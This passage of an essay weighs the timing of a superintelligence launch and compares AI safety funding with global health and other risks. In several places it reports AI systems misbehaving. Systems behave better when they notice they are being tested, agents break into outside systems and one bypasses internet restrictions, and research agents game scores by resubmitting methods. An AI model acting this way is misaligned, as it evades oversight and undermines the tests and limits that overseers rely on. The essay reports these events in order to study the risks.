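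This is sensible advice, but the model's tests may be more reliable than real ones. In the model, a system's results depend directly on how dangerous it is, whereas some current AI systems already recognise when they are being tested and behave better. If dangerous systems always passed, the average risk after a pass would be higher than after a pass on a reliable test, and people who trusted the result would launch too early. As Bostrom points out, tests are also useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch because of them.

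### The old, the young and the worse off

No single date is best for everyone. In the 10% example, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. A real 20-year-old should be willing to wait even longer, because almost all her risk of dying lies decades ahead. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

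Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have less time left. But old people have already had more life than young people, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. He replies with the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far.

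On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. This view would favour the young and justify a much longer wait. Bostrom thinks it is appealing mainly because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom valued the time they had left. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

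Old people also care about their grandchildren, and young people care about their parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That seems right for launch dates a few years apart, but perhaps not for extinction. A grandmother may accept her own death and still think the death of her whole family would be far worse than the sum of their lost years.

### Other ways to save the living

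Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They would like humanity to build smarter-than-human minds eventually, once people know how to do it safely. They compare rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because the altitude makes you uncomfortable, instead of looking for a path down the mountain.

This is a good objection to the 97% figure, which comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. It is weaker against the rest of the paper, because Bostrom's other models allow people to wait. With a starting risk of 99%, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the wait in those models is about 14 years if safety progress is 10% a year and about 50 years if it is 1%. The two sides disagree at least as much about how dangerous superintelligence is, and how fast people can make it safer, as about whose lives count.

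Bostrom agrees with them that medicine could advance without superintelligence, and says a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. This is a serious gap in a paper about people who are dying now. If medicine without superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the wait in the 10% example would grow from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%. Brain preservation, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would have a similar effect if it worked, because people who died during the wait might still reach the long life afterwards.

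### Consent and what people value

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure, or asked the families. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes consent his main demand. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

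Sick people haven't agreed to a delay either, but it would leave them facing illnesses they already have, whereas a failed launch would kill healthy people who had voted against it. This is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a delay, at least while the risk is high.

Haggstrom also thinks most people care about much more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Readers on LessWrong similarly objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they can understand. One of them argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on any real chance of immortality. If people in the Middle Ages had been offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of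 extinction, they would have accepted under the simple rule, and probably nobody would be alive today.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. He said that wanting the world not to end belongs in an impersonal analysis, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He compared himself to someone who sets out the trade-offs for a patient and lets the patient decide.

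These are fair answers from a philosopher, but the paper doesn't always keep the distinction clear. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Haggstrom suspects that its stated limits are a way to deny responsibility for its conclusions, and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. Bostrom accepted that people may well quote it carelessly.

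In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the simple rule then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second, even though it would leave some people alive to have descendants. Bostrom answered that the rule shows only whether life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy can't settle the question by itself.

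### How a pause could go wrong

Even if people agreed on the best date, they might make things worse by trying to meet it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Research might move to countries that take less care, or to the military if governments exempt it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems. A temporary ban might become permanent, because each new group of leaders could have its own reasons to put off the launch.

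Bostrom most favours a pause by a single company that is ahead of its rivals. It needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but that also makes it short. A government could impose a longer pause, with more danger of bureaucracy or military control. An international ban could last longest and stop work from moving abroad, but it might require surveillance that a future tyrant could use.

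None of these dangers shows that hurrying is safer. Competition makes a pause hard to organise, but it also makes companies cut corners if nobody pauses. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

### Calls to slow down, and the pauses so far

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement sets no deadline for meeting these conditions.

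AI companies have been less willing to commit themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Bostrom's point that a company must have a lead before it can use it up by pausing.

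Companies paused some work later in the year, after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

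OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

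These pauses show that companies can stop when something goes wrong, even in the middle of a race. Most were very short compared with those in Bostrom's models. If safety research halves the risk every year, two weeks of it would lower a 10% risk to about 9.7%. A short pause could do more good than this if the company used it to fix one particular fault.

Haggstrom had worried that Dario Amodei would read Bostrom's paper as encouragement to press ahead. On 12 September, Amodei instead published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could make a later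 slowdown easier to check, but they don't oblige either company to slow down. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

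Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the subject, with the next exchange due by November. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level in a race and close to building dangerous systems, both could temporarily suspend large training runs. This would require much more than an incident channel, because each side would probably have to let inspectors confirm that its biggest data centres were idle.

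## Whether other problems have a better claim

A donor with $1 billion could buy malaria nets, pay for better monitoring of new viruses or fund alignment research. The transition to superintelligence has priority only if it has a stronger claim than problems like malaria and new viruses on premise 4, that effort helps, and premise 5, that the world is making too little effort.

### People and money

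By a rough count, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The count probably misses many people, because much of the growth is happening outside specialist organisations. When a language model was used to classify accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract, the share about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Fewer than one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder.

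Donations are growing quickly too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running guide to the field's donors, reports that Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its donations in 2026. It estimates that Longview Philanthropy will give about $350 million that year, Macroscopic Ventures $100 million, and a fund called SFF $20 million to $40 million. If Coefficient Giving gave at least as much in 2025 as in 2024, the four will give roughly $800 million in 2026. Some of this money may be counted twice, since Manifund describes Longview as mainly an adviser to other donors. The total excludes the OpenAI Foundation and direct spending by companies and governments.

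*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned spending on data centres and other capital projects, which is about $900 for every dollar from the four donors. The ratio shows how quickly the companies can expand what safety researchers have to keep up with. It doesn't prove that safety gets too little money, because inspecting a bridge also costs far less than building it.

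The problem is much less neglected than it was in 2009, when GOOD began its series and few people outside some small institutes worked on it. AI companies now have their own safety teams, and *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public judges risks, notes that the subject has reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. If yearly spending has grown from $1 million to $1 billion, an extra dollar now adds a thousandth as much to the total in percentage terms as it would have then.

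The growth in effort since 2009 doesn't make an extra dollar a thousand times less useful, because researchers then had no capable models to study and much of their work was guesswork. The new effort is also uneven. Companies have good reasons to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to prepare for faults that would appear only in a system far more capable than any they sell.

### Automated alignment research

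The best recent evidence that effort can help comes from an experiment in which AI systems did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and social bias.

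Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents then shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

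On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30% overall, and one that closed the whole gap on the first but none on the second would score zero. Chen and his colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

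The agents reduced all ten failures. On a test they had never seen, their top method beat the original model every time, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

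The contest wasn't fair, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also broke the rules in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score.

The full system also fell far short of eliminating sycophancy, closing only 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparison runs. A more ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the situation people would face with superintelligence, where a weaker system would have to help align a stronger one, but the gap in ability between the two models was tiny.

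The main limitation for superintelligence is that all ten failures already had tests. Engineers can test whether a model agrees with a user who wrongly says Sydney is the capital of Australia, because they know the right answer. They have no such test for whether a system that understands physics better than they do is honest about its plans.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose people use one AI system to help align its successor. If the research obviously fails, they know not to trust the successor. But much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so the work could look convincing while containing a serious mistake that neither people nor the AI noticed. A second AI may miss the mistake too if it learned from the same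 data. The research would then lead people to release the successor when they might otherwise have waited.

Chen and colleagues are also concerned that AI capabilities might improve faster than alignment, simply because gains in capabilities are easier to detect. The agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so research on them would be much slower.

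The experiment therefore supports premise 4 for faults that people can already measure. It also suggests that donors should probably leave those faults to the companies, which can fix them cheaply. An extra dollar is likely to do more good on problems nobody can yet measure, although the evidence that money helps is weakest there.

### Help that speeds up the race

Safety work could even do harm by speeding up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Yudkowsky had spent most of two decades warning about artificial general intelligence when Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, partly by helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

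Concern about safety can also give people a reason to join the race. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Charles Jones describes how each laboratory might reason that the others will carry on even if it slows down, and that if it continues, it may at least be safer than they are. Every laboratory can believe this even though they can't all be safer than the rest.

Bringing superintelligence forward even slightly could cancel out the benefit of a useful discovery. If each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, each extra month lowers it by about 0.08 points. A research programme that directly lowers the risk by 0.05 points but brings superintelligence forward by a month would therefore do more harm than good.

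Nobody knows how large this effect has been, because other companies might have built similar systems a year or two later, with less interest in safety. The worry is also stronger for research that makes models more obedient, since that makes them easier to sell. It is weaker for research on how governments can check each other's data centres, which does little for anyone's product. Donors can reduce the danger by choosing carefully what to fund, since some work called safety research may not make people safer.

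### The price of a life

Even if only people alive today count, AI safety could be one of the best ways to save lives or a fairly poor one. If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 of the world's eight billion people in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the effect is a tenth as large, each life costs $12,500.

GiveWell (2021), which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, provides the standard comparison. On its page, updated in November 2025, it estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 by encouraging vaccination and $5,500 with malaria nets. Saving a life through AI safety is therefore clearly cheaper on the first assumption and clearly more expensive on the second.

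| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | 4 million | $250 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0036 | about 286,000 | $3,500 |
| 0.0023 | about 182,000 | $5,500 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

All these effects are plausible. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. That guess gives the top row if the risk is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers, and the $12,500 row if the risk is 0.1%, the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill used. No study could detect the difference between these effects, because that would require observing the same century with and without the spending.

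GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates are uncertain too. GiveWell calls them "extremely rough", although researchers can at least run trials and count how many children die with and without the treatment. Costs also differ widely between places, which the averages don't show. In March 2024, GiveWell expected malaria medicine to save a life for about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and for $6,500 in Togo.

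Saving an additional life also tends to cost more than these averages. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell now accepts programmes that do six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, down from eight. At the threshold, the same amount of good now costs a third more. This slightly helps the case for AI safety, but AI safety spending must also have diminishing returns, and nobody has measured how fast they set in.

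Accounting for age makes the comparison slightly less favourable to AI safety. A child who survives malaria may gain 60 years, while people alive today have about 40 left on average. If each year of life counts equally, AI safety has to be 1.5 times as effective to match the same charity. Adjustments like this are small compared with the five-hundredfold range in the table.

A donor who counts only the living could therefore reasonably choose either. There is still much to do in global health. More than four million young children die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and GiveWell calculates that seven in eight of those deaths wouldn't happen if child mortality were as low as in rich countries.

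### What a country should pay

Governments in rich countries will pay much more to save a life than GiveWell will. American agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a regulation is worth its cost. If the United States spent $1 billion and lowered the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save about 3,400 Americans in expectation, at roughly $300,000 each. The programme could therefore be an excellent choice for the American government, even if it ignored everyone abroad, but a poor one for a donor who could buy malaria nets instead.

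Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much a country should pay. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much to them in safety as it would be in consumption. That gives:

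share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls if people spend 1% more on reducing it. Jones first tries deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income.

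His full calculation allows for diminishing returns. In the main case the risk is again 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that maximum. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also cared about a future population the size of today's, the recommended spending would rise to 29.5%.

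Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, and it was at least 1% in 65% of runs. For the United States, Gilson puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year. But in a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the main case, even the first dollar would not be worth spending.

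These results, like the cost per life, depend on how much risk the spending would remove. Jones assumed that the share of the removable risk eliminated by spending a year's income was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 99%. He had no data for this, and someone who expected most values to be near zero would find that spending nothing was best in many more runs. His result shows that a country doesn't need to expect disaster or care about distant generations to justify a large budget, but it still needs some reason to think the money would reduce the risk.

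The field also couldn't absorb $310 billion at once, since that would come to about $280 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. Jones's comparison with COVID-19 suggests a more practical way to understand the figure. In 2020 the United States gave up about 4% of its income, mainly by reducing economic activity, to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. A country could similarly give up income for AI safety by accepting slower development, which wouldn't require hiring any researchers.

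### Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

These arguments for public spending also apply to other disasters. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't think democratic governments can justify their spending by appealing to the value of all future generations, because the same appeal would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

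For the same reduction in risk, AI safety protects more people. Suppose $1 billion lowers the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by 0.01 percentage points. That saves 100,000 expected lives at $10,000 each, eight times the cost in the AI example. But the same money might easily have more effect on nuclear war, because governments have decades of experience with hotlines, inspections and arms treaties. If it reduced the risk of nuclear war by eight times as much as the risk from AI, the cost per life saved would be the same.

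Pandemic prevention has more reliable benefits. Pandemics are known to happen, and Jones cites more than seven million deaths from COVID-19. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would save lives in ordinary outbreaks even if the worst pandemic never came. They would also help if someone used AI to design a virus, so part of the work on pandemics is work on AI risk too.

Climate change is probably less likely than superintelligence to kill everyone, but it is already doing damage, and people know many ways to reduce it. It is also far less neglected. The world invests more than a trillion dollars a year in clean energy, so an extra $1 billion adds less than 0.1%. Some climate projects may still be a good use of money, since a neglected technology could be a much better investment than another solar farm.

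Expecting superintelligence to solve other problems soon can be a reason to help people sooner, though it might seem a reason to leave those problems alone. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) announced a rise from $175 million, mainly because the foundation expected more money for global health in future. The foundation also thought that AI, if people managed the transition safely, could make the world so rich that it would need such donations less later. Donating now could save children who would otherwise die of malaria before they could share in that wealth.

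### Harm that AI already does

Some critics think worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction. One answer it offers is that warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with existing harm.

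In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability, while their products harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They also object on engineering grounds that a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can say what tests it must pass to be safe. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

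*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts the public, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then answered questions about the risks.

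The headlines about extinction made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

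These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, that people can only worry about one thing at a time. But they measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, and the critics are mostly concerned about money, laws and researchers' time. A parliament that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software. There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether concern about superintelligence has displaced other work in this way. Coefficient Giving increased its spending on both AI and global health in 2026, so one budget needn't grow at the other's expense, but it is a single foundation with rapidly growing funds.

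The two kinds of work also overlap. Social bias, privacy violations and invented facts, which all harm people now, were among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. The overlap is smaller for other problems. Better alignment won't compensate an illustrator who has lost her job, and a perfectly obedient model will still make fake pornography if its owner allows it.

AI companies plausibly benefit from talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound powerful and because strict licensing could keep out smaller rivals. This is a reason to check their claims and to distrust rules they write for themselves. It can't show that the danger is imaginary, since companies can also profit from real dangers. Hinton, Bengio and others have also called for a ban on superintelligence, which would cost the companies a great deal.

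Gebru and Torres's point about testing is harder to answer, and people who fear superintelligence often say something similar. If nobody can say what would make a superintelligence safe, that is a good reason not to build one. Their argument weakens the hope of building a beneficial superintelligence more than it weakens the claim that the danger deserves attention.

### Hopes of salvation

Other critics say the Singularity repeats an old religious story, in which the present world ends and a higher being saves the faithful from death. They are right about the resemblance. Yudkowsky once gave reaching the Singularity as his interim meaning of life, and people who fear death have an obvious motive to believe that a machine will soon end it. *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article whose critics thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

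A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the belief is true. It is most useful as a warning about wishful thinking. Good's date of 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and so did Yudkowsky's target of 2010. When someone proposes a new date, it is worth asking what evidence would make them give it up.

This criticism also applies much better to the promise than to the danger. People may believe they could live for 1,400 years because they want it to be true, but few want to believe that a machine will kill their children. Fear could still attract some people if they enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history. Without good evidence about why people hold these beliefs, it is better to judge the arguments than to guess at the motives.

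### Dividing the work

Even if AI safety is now the best use of an extra dollar, it won't always be. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year and can save an expected life for $1,250, and that this cost doubles each time yearly spending doubles. At $4 billion a year, saving another expected life would cost $5,000, about the same as through GiveWell's charities. Donors should then divide further money between the two. If the cost is already $12,500, AI safety is past that point, and a donor who counts only people alive today should prefer malaria nets.

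A donor also has to consider how other funders will respond. GiveWell points out that if someone gives $50 to a programme GiveWell was going to fund anyway, it can move $50 of its own money to the next programme on its list. The same can happen in AI safety, where a few large funders support many of the organisations. A small donor might do more good by backing a project that those funders have overlooked or can't support.

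People who accept that AI will shape the future don't all have to work on it directly. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding doubts that campaigning for a pause is among the best ways to reduce suffering, because he thinks other work is more promising and isn't sure a realistic pause would help. In other essays he suggests improving institutions, diplomacy and public values, which would affect how people use AI no matter who builds it. A diplomat who helps two rival governments trust each other's inspectors might contribute more to a safe transition than she would as a mediocre programmer, and her work would still be useful if superintelligence never arrived.

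Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how soon transformative AI will come, but the foundation still funds work on AI alongside vaccines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and iron-enriched flour in India. Alexander, one of its leaders, sees a modest benefit in spreading money across different views of the world. Otis, another leader, thinks that comparing the returns on each grant already accounts for this.
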